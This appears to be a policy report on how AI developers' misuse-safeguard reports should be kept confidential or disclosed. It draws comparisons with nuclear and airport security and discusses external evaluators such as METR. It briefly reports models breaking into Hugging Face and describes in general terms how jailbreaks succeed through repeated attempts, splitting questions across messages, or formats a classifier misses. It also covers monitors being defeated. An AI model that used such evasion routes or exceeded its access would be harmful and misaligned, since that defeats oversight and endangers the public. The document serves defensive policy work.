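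METR already restricts access among its own staff through six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. But reviewers can become targets, and a detailed list of working jailbreaks would be considerably more valuable to a thief than the key for using public AI models that attackers stole from METR in March 2026. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

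### Compared with a nuclear hearing

A residents' group in a nuclear licensing hearing can also ask for an expert to read protected documents. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear hearing | AI company's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | The group, though the expert must need the documents and pass background checks | The company |
| Who decides what to withhold? | Usually the organisation that produced the document, or NRC staff if they hold it, under rules set by the NRC | The company |
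| Who settles a dispute? | The presiding officer | The company has the last word on redactions, though METR can disclose that they affected its findings |

The first difference, who chooses the reviewer, matters most. The group can choose an expert who doubts the plant is safe, and the plant's owner can't replace her with someone friendlier, whereas an AI company can pick a reviewer whose methods it knows and likes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the choice less dependent on management, but according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

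The nuclear expert can also use her findings to argue against a licence before judges who have the power to act on them. METR can only publish its conclusions and hope that Anthropic, a regulator or the public responds.

METR can publish its conclusions, whereas an expert in a nuclear hearing has to keep the protected details inside the hearing. The expert may also wait months for access or, as at Diablo Canyon, never get it. METR started work at Anthropic in August and published in early November.

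### The case for voluntary access

That speed is one argument for letting companies decide who gets access. Congress has passed no law requiring Anthropic to give METR's staff access, and a company can offer it before lawmakers agree on who should have it. Companies may also be more open with a reviewer they trust than with a regulator who can fine them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access catches problems other testing can't. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but some risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo argues that a final test could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Apollo had an interest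 in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound. An embedded reviewer of misuse safeguards could have noticed that Anthropic's classifiers weren't running on contractors' conversations, which no test of the public model would have revealed.

### Independent of whom?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

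METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it assesses, and its research could become harder if one of them withdrew that support. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

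METR's record is also evidence that it doesn't merely endorse what Anthropic writes. It called the evidence in one report inadequate and found the wording of another less informative than it should have been. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning publicly about faster AI research since September, so the main conclusion in November was one the company could accept. A finding that a popular product's safeguards don't work would be a harder test, because Anthropic would have to spend money or lose customers to fix them.

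Gyges's point about authority is more serious than the one about friendships. METR could adopt stricter rules on personal ties, but it can't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Reviewers who want to be invited back may soften their criticism without anyone asking them to. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because they can't read the evidence a blunter reviewer would have cited.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that confidential review would have a problem even if the reviewers were perfectly independent, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor can check accounts against accounting standards, but an AI evaluator often has to make a judgement call. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't challenge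 that judgement or use the evidence to develop better standards.

This objection is weaker for misuse safeguards, because a jailbreak either produces the dangerous answer or it doesn't. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A reviewer could publish how many attacks she tried, how skilled the attackers were and how many attacks succeeded, while keeping the attacks themselves secret. A second reviewer, preferably one the developer didn't choose, could repeat the test in private and report whether she got the same result.

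## How do AI safeguards differ from fences, guards and airport screening?

Keeping a jailbreak secret does little good if attackers can easily find it themselves. A saboteur who fails to get into a power plant may never get a second chance, while someone misusing a chatbot can rephrase a refused question in seconds. This is the main reason to doubt that rules written for plants and airports suit AI.

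### When hiding a defence works

In 2004, Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, published a model to resolve an apparent contradiction between the computer experts' maxim that there is "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, as Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* explains. Secrecy makes sense for a military plan because publishing it would mostly help the enemy. Openness makes sense for much open-source software because outsiders can find and fix its flaws. Disclosures that would help both sides are the hard cases.

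How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could learn without it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who has seen the pit can walk around it and tell friends where it is. Hiding a safeguard therefore works best against a first attack, and less well when attackers can try again, learn from failure and share what they learn.

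A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. AI developers use both hidden defences and ones that users notice. A user can tell at once when a classifier refuses a question, but may not notice a system that checks conversations afterwards, at least until the developer bans someone because of what it found.

The security specialist Adam Shostack thought Swire had underrated the difficulty of estimating how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) argued that defenders make bad decisions if their estimate is too low. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. An AI developer has the same problem, because it can count the requests it blocked but can't see what users concluded from the refusals.

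In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is a good thing to hide because its owner can easily replace it after a leak. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding the rest of a design can also slow attackers down, but it is a mistake to rely on this as the main protection.

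AI safeguards have no exact equivalent of a cryptographic key. The closest is probably the score at which a classifier blocks a request, since a developer can change it quickly. A developer can't fix a classifier's blind spots as easily, because it may not know where they are. Hall and colleagues also point out that people can game a measure once they know it, a problem with no good parallel in computer security. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports publishing a general description of how a safeguard works, but not the exact score a user must stay below.

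### A plant, an airport and an AI service

Swire's questions have different answers in the three settings:

| | Power plant | Airport checkpoint | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often can one attacker try? | Probably once | A few times, at the risk of arrest | Many times, until the developer closes the account |
| What does failure teach? | Little, if it ends in death or prison | Something, since passengers see much of the procedure | The refusal arrives at once and the attacker can change the wording |
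| How easily can attackers share a method? | Less easily, because sites differ | Fairly easily, where airports use similar equipment | Very easily, as text anyone can paste |
| Does openness help defenders? | A little, because few people can improve the defences | Somewhat | Considerably, because rival developers face similar attacks |

The AI service comes closest to the conditions in which Swire favours openness. The airport checkpoint is in between, because an attacker can study it as an ordinary passenger but can't safely test it with a bomb.

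Some security professionals rejected such comparisons altogether. Aitel, who ran a security company, told Swire that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. In *Security & Obscurity*, Swire (2004) answered similar criticism by pointing out that guards and firewalls both control what gets through. He thought a single model could explain why openness is more often right for computers. That is a fair defence of the model, but Aitel's example still matters for AI because guards will usually know that someone has broken through the fence, whereas a developer may have no record that a jailbreak worked if its classifier labelled the conversation harmless.

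### What a 99 percent success rate means

If a defence stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 400 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A plant manager might accept this defence, because an attacker probably gets only one attempt. In an AI service, the same defence will almost certainly fail against someone who can try 1,000 times. Testers can also raise a jailbreak's reported success rate just by repeating it, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows with a similar calculation. Readers therefore learn very little from a safeguard report that gives a percentage without the number of attempts per question.

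Real attempts are rarely independent, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that the formula may not hold for attackers who adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the table suggests.

Other attackers will do worse, because some questions are harder to get past a safeguard than others. Suppose a classifier misses 2 percent of attempts at half of all dangerous questions and never misses the other half. It stops 99 percent of attempts on average, but an attacker who picks one question at random and tries it 1,000 times has only about a 50 percent chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a less extreme version of this. The failure rate on any one problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate across problems usually fell much more slowly because a few problems were very hard.

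One success may not be enough for an attacker either. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks that work at least once from those that work every time. A method that works half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of working at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1 percent chance of working in all ten. An attacker who needs dozens of answers can retry each question, but she has to recognise a correct answer, which a novice may not be able to do.

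Account bans limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the developer closes an account after ten attempts, the attacker has a 9.6 percent chance with each account and needs 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Identity checks make those accounts harder to get. Monitoring can help even more if it lets the developer exclude a person for good, because a failed attempt can then end the attack, as it can at the power plant. If each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance of permanent exclusion, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent, however long she is willing to keep trying.

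But banning individuals doesn't stop a large group. If 1,000 people make one independent attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 99.996 percent, and that person can share the method. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines how attacks spread among players who tried to trick each other's AI systems. Players were more likely to reuse an attack that had succeeded against them, and 64 percent of reuses copied it character for character. After a player changed a defence, the success rate of related attacks fell by between 16.5 and 37.8 percentage points, depending on the definition of "related". The success rate of the exact text that had got through fell by 47.4 points. A quick repair therefore helps most against people who copy an attack without changing it.

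*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring the time an attacker would need instead of the percentage of attempts blocked. Its hypothetical developer pays testers to get past its safeguards. Each time a tester would have been banned, the developer instead adds the time needed to get a new account to the tester's total. It then estimates how many novices would give up.

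In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that works on every question becomes public, but the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because novices need time to use the answers. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict the model within one month would act in time. Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain numbers, and it doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests. It still shows how a safeguard can be worth having even when someone is certain to defeat it.

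Government tests support the focus on time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes finding a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests in every system tested. But the time the institute's experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

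### Speed, baselines and open criticism

AI also changes much faster than a power plant. A fence may stand for decades, while a developer can replace a model within months and retrain a classifier within days. A seven-month wait for documents, as in some nuclear hearings, would make most reviews of an AI safeguard pointless. But rapid change can also make secrecy more effective while it lasts, just as yesterday's map would be useless if the owner of Swire's pits moved them every night. The speed of AI therefore supports short periods of secrecy rather than none.

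Nuclear plants have an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to plan for. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The same safeguard could therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other.

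FAR.AI's results suggest that a common baseline is possible. In July 2026, it compared four models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It cost $58 to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It also published a minimum standard based on defences that developers already use. Until regulators adopt a similar standard, readers can't judge a safeguard report unless it describes the attacker the developer had in mind. The NRC can keep its detailed description of the attacker secret because its inspectors apply the same one to every plant.

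A young science also needs open criticism. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymised data, which organisations published until researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous records from AOL and Netflix. A confidential reviewer might have caught the mistake in one set of records, but the published attacks changed how a whole field handled data.

There is also good evidence against full disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. But critics of a safeguard can often work from the test methods and results, without seeing a working attack.

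In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally unless something favours one side. A developer that runs its own model can repair a flaw for every user at once, which favours the defenders. If the developer doesn't know how to repair the flaw, the attackers have the advantage.

### Profit and licences

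AI developers can gain commercially from secrecy. Swire's later work treated this motive separately from security, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. An AI developer might lose customers if a rival copied its classifier that rarely blocks innocent requests, whereas a power company is unlikely to lose customers because another plant copied its fence.

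This difference is easy to exaggerate. Scanner manufacturers have trade secrets too, and Swire expected government agencies to hide too much because they face no competition. The prospect of an advantage over rivals may also encourage a developer to invest in better safeguards. But secrecy between AI developers harms the public in an unusual way. Someone refused by one model can try another within a minute, so the public's safety depends heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards. That is a reason for a developer to share the design of a good defence with its rivals, even if the exact settings stay secret.

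The NRC can also refuse or withdraw a plant's licence, whereas American AI developers generally don't need one. Mark and Scher discuss an approval system that draws on nuclear, aviation and drug regulation. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before training or releasing it. They think courts would probably allow this, but that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

Secrecy rules can work without licences. The penalties for disclosing nuclear Safeguards Information apply to people who hold no licence, and several states can fine AI developers. But the lack of a licence weakens the argument for leaving matters to the regulator. If an official who reads about a dangerous flaw can't restrict the model, public pressure may be the only thing that makes the developer act.

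### Released weights and foreign reviewers

The comparison with guarded buildings is weakest for models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can run such a model on her own computer, where the developer can't count her attempts or ban her. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that these models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Secrecy has some use even here. A post for CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity gives some protection because it makes attackers do more work, although the post's author had helped to popularise the slogan against obscurity. Written instructions for removing a model's safeguards could save a novice weeks, so there is a case for withholding them. The case for withholding a general description is much weaker when an attacker can take the safeguards apart at home.

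AI services also have users and regulators in many countries, while a nuclear plant answers mainly to one government. Reviewers abroad can read protected material if the developer agrees. British government testers did so at Anthropic, and OpenAI also gave them access to classifiers that weren't public, according to Charnock and colleagues. But an American secrecy law couldn't exempt a British agency's copy from Britain's disclosure law. A rule for AI would need agreements with other governments, or reviewers abroad would have to read the documents without keeping them.

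### People who never agreed to keep a secret

A nuclear guard learns about a plant's defences through her job, which also requires her to keep them secret. A private researcher can discover a jailbreak at home, and the First Amendment would make it hard for the government to stop her from publishing it.

Mark and Scher discuss Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. In the 1990s, US export rules treated such programs much like weapons and required a licence. Bernstein argued that the rules stopped him from teaching his method, publishing it or presenting it at conferences. A federal district court agreed that his software was protected speech. The appeals court distinguished between code that people read and code that only instructs a machine. The case ended without a binding precedent.

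A jailbreak is hard to place on either side of that line because it is often ordinary English meant to make a machine do something. A researcher who explains one in an academic paper would have a strong claim to protection, and the government would have to meet the demanding test for a prior restraint.

Even so, the government could protect safeguard reports without silencing independent researchers. It could require secrecy from employees, officials and reviewers who accept confidential access, as the power grid rules do through nondisclosure agreements. A researcher who finds the same weakness on her own could still publish it, although she might agree to an embargo. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't cover model weights, so the government may have more power to restrict a model's release than discussion of its flaws.

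### Where the nuclear comparison still holds

The physical and computer security protecting unreleased model weights closely resembles the security of a nuclear plant. A developer's security plan might show where the servers are, who can reach them and how staff would detect a thief. Few people need these details, and they all work for the developer or its contractors. A thief may get only one good chance, but one success is enough because the developer can't take back a stolen copy. As Aitel's example of the chair suggests, the developer might not notice the theft. Publishing the plan would help thieves far more than defenders.

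A weakness that the developer hasn't repaired deserves similar protection, for the same reasons that justify an embargo. But according to the post for CERIAS, the trouble starts when owners try to hide a flaw indefinitely. A deadline for reporting progress would reduce that risk.

The comparison also holds for the details of hidden monitoring, such as the pattern of requests that leads staff to examine an account. Attackers can't learn these details from an ordinary refusal, but they can learn something from each ban, especially if they share what they find. The developer will therefore have to change the pattern from time to time.

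## What would a protected-disclosure rule for AI safeguard reports contain?

A few parts of a safeguard report should stay secret, such as an unrepaired weakness or the details of hidden monitoring. A rule that protected them would also have to specify who may read them, who can overrule the developer and when the secrecy ends. Researchers and members of Congress proposed parts of such a rule in 2026.

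### Making secrecy cost something

In May, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It would apply when authors claim that a powerful model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. They would place each claim in one of three tiers:

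| Tier | What others can see | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to repeat the test | Whatever the results support |
| Controlled | Everything for confidential reviewers; a summary and reasons for redactions for the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | The claim, and why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, never that a model is safe to release |

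The right-hand column is the most useful part. Authors can keep all their evidence secret, but they must claim less if they do. The US rules for nuclear plants, airports, chemical sites and the power grid limit who may read the evidence, but they don't limit what its owner may claim based on it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an imaginary paper that uses 2,400 secret questions to test whether a model helps people make weapons. The reviewers accept the conclusion but publish three reservations, without revealing any of the questions: the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8 percent of a sample, the model had no tools that would let it work as an agent, and nobody checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test.

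Vishwarupe and colleagues expect each such review to take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, and would begin with at most five papers per conference. Reviewing a complete safeguard report would probably take longer.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposed four levels of disclosure: public, public with redactions, shared with vetted people, and released after a delay. The levels can overlap, since a developer could show a page to vetted reviewers now and publish it in six months.

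Navaie's procedure for choosing a level is more valuable than the levels themselves. A committee must sign a written justification that covers:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how harmful that would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which level applies
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

The restriction can be refused if any part is missing. A public log lists the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the committee members. Anyone can challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case reviews it.

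The original committee includes the researcher whose work is under discussion, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. A company would presumably want the researcher's seat, which is tolerable as long as it can't fill the other two seats with its allies.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations to examine the evidence, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

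This choice affects secrecy because an evaluator who works for the government creates federal records, so FOIA applies to her notes from the start. A private organisation's notes come under FOIA only once an agency obtains them. MONITOR would also require approval before a developer could release a model, which makes the public summary more important because people will want to know why officials approved a release.

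FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors on the July version (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Trahan has since revised the bill, so the clauses described here may have changed.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would assess the developer at least every six months, with access to unredacted material. It would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report before officials read it. The report would have to describe any important limits the developer had placed on the organisation's access.

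The developer would publish a redacted copy and a "high-level summary" within 30 days. Officials could read the full report on request. If the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 30 days to review it. The bill gives researchers and journalists no such right.

A drafter who borrowed these clauses would need to repair three of them:

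- **Grounds for redaction.** A developer could redact its own reports to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase that could cover almost every page of a safeguard report. The bill limits redactions in the outside assessments to what is "reasonably necessary", but sets no such limit for the developer's own reports.
- **FOIA.** The bill exempts the assessments from FOIA as a whole without naming Exemption 3, as statutes passed since 2009 must. The clause also leaves out the unredacted copies of a developer's own reports, which the department would receive too.
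- **Audits.** For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, one clause gives officials a redacted report. Another requires developers to send the department the full text of whatever they redact.

The department would also need enough staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's other duties, including licensing the verification organisations, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. If the office fell behind on redaction disputes, the developer's choices would stay in place.

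### What to protect, and who decides

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act is the best starting point for a definition of protected information. An AI version would protect specific details whose release would significantly help someone get around a safeguard. A test as broad as TSA's, which covers any detriment to transportation security, would be easier to apply and would catch some dangerous details that a narrow definition misses. But it would also let a developer withhold nearly anything about its safeguards.

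The rule needs a separate label for trade secrets, which TSA's rules lack. A developer could then keep the cost of running a classifier from its rivals without implying that disclosing it would create a security risk.

The developer has to mark the document first because nobody else knows it well enough. The marking should name the person responsible, as on the first page of a nuclear document, and include a written justification like Navaie's. If officials marked every report instead, they would be less likely to mark material to protect the company's image, but a report could go out of date while it waited for them.

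Developers should mark individual passages, following FERC's requirement that power companies separate the sensitive parts where feasible. Marking a whole report is quicker, but anyone who later wants to release the harmless parts has to find them first. When only passages are redacted, though, an attacker who sees a black bar after the words "our classifier fails when" learns where to look, so the developer may need to rewrite such a sentence instead of redacting it.

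A ban on using the label to hide embarrassing information is easy to write, since US law already has one for sensitive security information (SSI). The ban needs a test that a reviewer can apply, which is whether the passage would let an attacker do something she couldn't do without it. If the passage would change only what people think of the developer, the label doesn't apply. The ban also needs a penalty. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a paper is rejected if its authors claim the controlled tier in bad faith. A regulator could similarly fine a developer that misuses the label and publish the passage.

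### Who may read the protected parts

FERC's system, with its statement of need and nondisclosure agreement, is the best model for most reviewers. The FBI checks in the nuclear rules offer more protection against a malicious reader, but they can take too long for AI. A background check makes more sense for the few people who handle working jailbreaks.

Checks for conflicts of interest matter at least as much. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years, or received money from their organisation in the past two. These limits shrink an already small pool of experts. The alternative is to accept reviewers with ties and disclose those ties, which is easier but leaves readers to guess how much they matter.

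A reviewer's skill is harder to certify than their independence. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An official with a security clearance but only an afternoon for the work would probably have found fewer.

A drafter could base need to know on a specific objection, as the nuclear hearing rules do, or on a person's job, as the airport rules do. Granting access by job is faster, but it would shut out the independent researchers who are most likely to find a mistake. The rule should therefore require reviewers to name the claim they want to check. Someone testing biology filters could then read about the classifier without learning how the developer guards its model weights.

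If each reviewer reads only part of the report, they may all miss how the parts fit together. At least one reviewer should read the whole report, even if that makes her a more attractive target for people trying to steal it.

### Challenges, expiry and leaks

Anyone should be able to challenge a marking, as in Navaie's proposal. Someone outside both the company and the office that approved the marking should decide the challenge, and a court should then be able to review that decision, as with FERC's labels. TSA lets its own head make the final administrative decision, which saves time but gave Inspector General Roth little chance of winning. Allowing anyone to bring a challenge could overwhelm a small office, so it might hear only one challenge to each passage per year unless something had changed.

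A one-year limit would suit AI better than FERC's five years or the nuclear rules, under which most protection has no end date. The developer could renew a marking by explaining in writing why the danger remained. Otherwise it would have to publish the passage when the year ended, whereas FERC's rule requires an official's decision before release. Automatic release could expose a weakness that a rival's system still has, so rivals would need a warning before the deadline.

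The rule would need penalties for leaks. The nuclear rules allow prison for wilful violations, but that threat might scare off the volunteers a review system needs. Fines and a ban on future access would deter most of them from careless handling. The July version of FRONTIER would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation. Its sections on reports and assessments set no fine for a reviewer who leaks, although a verification organisation could lose its licence.

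A whistleblower exception must expressly cover private employees. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises a separate bill, GAAIA, for covering the whole industry and not letting people sign away their rights. It notes that the July text of FRONTIER contains none of these protections. An employee should at least be able to give a protected passage to the regulator or Congress.

Disclosures to the press are a harder case. The air marshal Robert MacLean got results by telling a reporter after his internal complaints had failed, but a reporter who received a working jailbreak might publish it. The exception could protect an employee who tells the press that a serious weakness exists and that managers ignored it, as long as she leaves out the method. If nobody believed her, she would have to rely on the regulator to confirm her account.

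### Sorting an imaginary report

Suppose a developer finishes a safeguard report on March 1, 2027. The report claims that the developer's safeguards keep a novice working alone from getting enough help to make a biological weapon. Two outside reviewers have read everything except the material in the last row of the table below. The sorting in the table is only an illustration.

| Item | Who may read it | Reason | Release |
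|---|---|---|---|
| Threat covered: a lone novice seeking a biological weapon | Public | Readers can't judge a defence without knowing the attacker | March 1 |
| Types of safeguard: classifiers, identity checks, monitoring | Public | General descriptions help attackers little | March 1 |
| Test design: 12 testers, 100 dangerous questions, up to ten tries at each | Public, without the questions | Readers need to know how hard the test was | March 1; questions when the developer retires them |
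| Overall results: testers got usable answers to 12 questions | Public | The score reveals no method | March 1 |
| Exact thresholds: the blocking score, and the seven blocked requests that lead to an account review | Vetted reviewers | An attacker could stay just below them | When the developer changes them, or March 1, 2028 unless renewed |
| Unfixed weakness: the classifier misses 8 percent of dangerous requests in one format | Vetted reviewers; the public learns the miss rate but not the format | The format would work immediately | Miss rate on March 1, 30 days after discovery; format once an outside tester confirms the repair |
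| Fixed weakness: splitting a question across several messages | Public | Other developers can learn from it | March 17, 30 days after an outside tester confirmed the repair |
| Reviewer disagreement: one of the two thinks the testers lacked skill | Public | Readers should know that the experts differ | March 1 |
| Outage: the classifiers were off for nine days in January on one product | Public | The gap is closed, so secrecy would only save embarrassment | March 1 |
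| Suspects: messages from accounts that police are investigating | Government only | Publication could warn the suspects | When the investigation ends, without names; officials reconsider by September 1 |

A reasonable critic could disagree about who should see several of these items. Announcing that a format beats the classifier 8 percent of the time might prompt people to look for it, so a more cautious rule would publish only that a serious weakness exists. It might also withhold the format from reviewers, since any of them could leak it. But then officials would have to test the repair themselves, and they may not know how.

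She could also object to publishing the repaired weakness on March 17 if another company's model still had it. The developer should then warn that company and set a later publication date.

Someone who favours openness would publish the thresholds, because attackers can find them anyway by sending requests until the classifier blocks one, and researchers could use the exact settings to check the developer's results. This argument is good for the blocking score if attackers can try thousands of times, but weaker for the account review, because attackers could lose an account with each attempt.

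The strongest objection is that if the suspects got usable answers, a real attack has contradicted the developer's claim without the reviewers knowing. The developer should tell the reviewers whether the suspects succeeded and, if so, which safeguard failed. It can do this without handing over names or messages.

### The least a public summary must say

Most people will read only a summary. The July text of FRONTIER doesn't say what its "high-level summary" must contain, so it could be a single reassuring paragraph. Vishwarupe and colleagues want every safety claim to include the version tested, the setting, the safeguards switched on during the test and the main uncertainties. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that companies use internally, say developers should also disclose how they have tried to defeat their own safeguards.

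A reader also needs to know what is missing and whether it matters. Together these requirements produce eight lines, which the imaginary developer could fill in as follows:

| The summary must state | In the example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and the model version it covers | A lone novice can't get enough help to make a biological weapon from the version released on March 1 |
| The attacker the developer assumed | No specialist training, no partners; the developer makes no claim about groups or experts |
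| The safeguards tested, and any difference from those in use | The same classifiers and account checks that customers meet; one product lacked the classifiers for nine days in January |
| Who tested them, for how long and with how many tries | 12 professional testers, 40 hours each, up to ten tries per question |
| The result and its uncertainty | Usable answers to 12 of 100 questions, or roughly 7 to 20 percent allowing for chance |
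| Open weaknesses, and whether the result includes them | One format gets past the classifier 8 percent of the time; the testers didn't know about it, so the result excludes it |
| What is missing, why and until when | Test questions, thresholds and one format, for security; evidence in a police investigation; dates as above |
| Who read the missing parts, and where they disagree | Two reviewers read all but the police evidence; one thinks the testers lacked skill |

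The summary should give a reader enough information to disagree with the developer. A reader who saw only the result would think that a novice gets an answer to about one in eight dangerous questions, which is probably too few to build a weapon.

While the weakness remains open, a novice who knows the format and tries each question ten times could expect to get about 57 percent of her questions past the classifier (1 − 0.92¹⁰), if attempts are independent. A reader could reasonably conclude that the claim isn't justified until the developer repairs the weakness.

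The developer might reply that the format is hard to find, that the model itself refuses many of the requests that get through, or that most accounts would face a review before the tenth try. The public can't check those replies, so the reviewers, who can, should state in the summary whether they accept them.

Leaving out a single line can make the summary misleading even if every published number is correct. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell how hard the testers tried. If the developer doesn't say that the result excludes the open weakness, the 12 percent appears to include it.

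When a developer refuses to fill in a line, the regulator could apply the NeurIPS proposal's remedy and make the developer narrow its claim. If this developer wouldn't disclose its open weaknesses even in general terms, it could still publish that 12 testers got answers to 12 questions, but not that its safeguards were enough to stop a novice.
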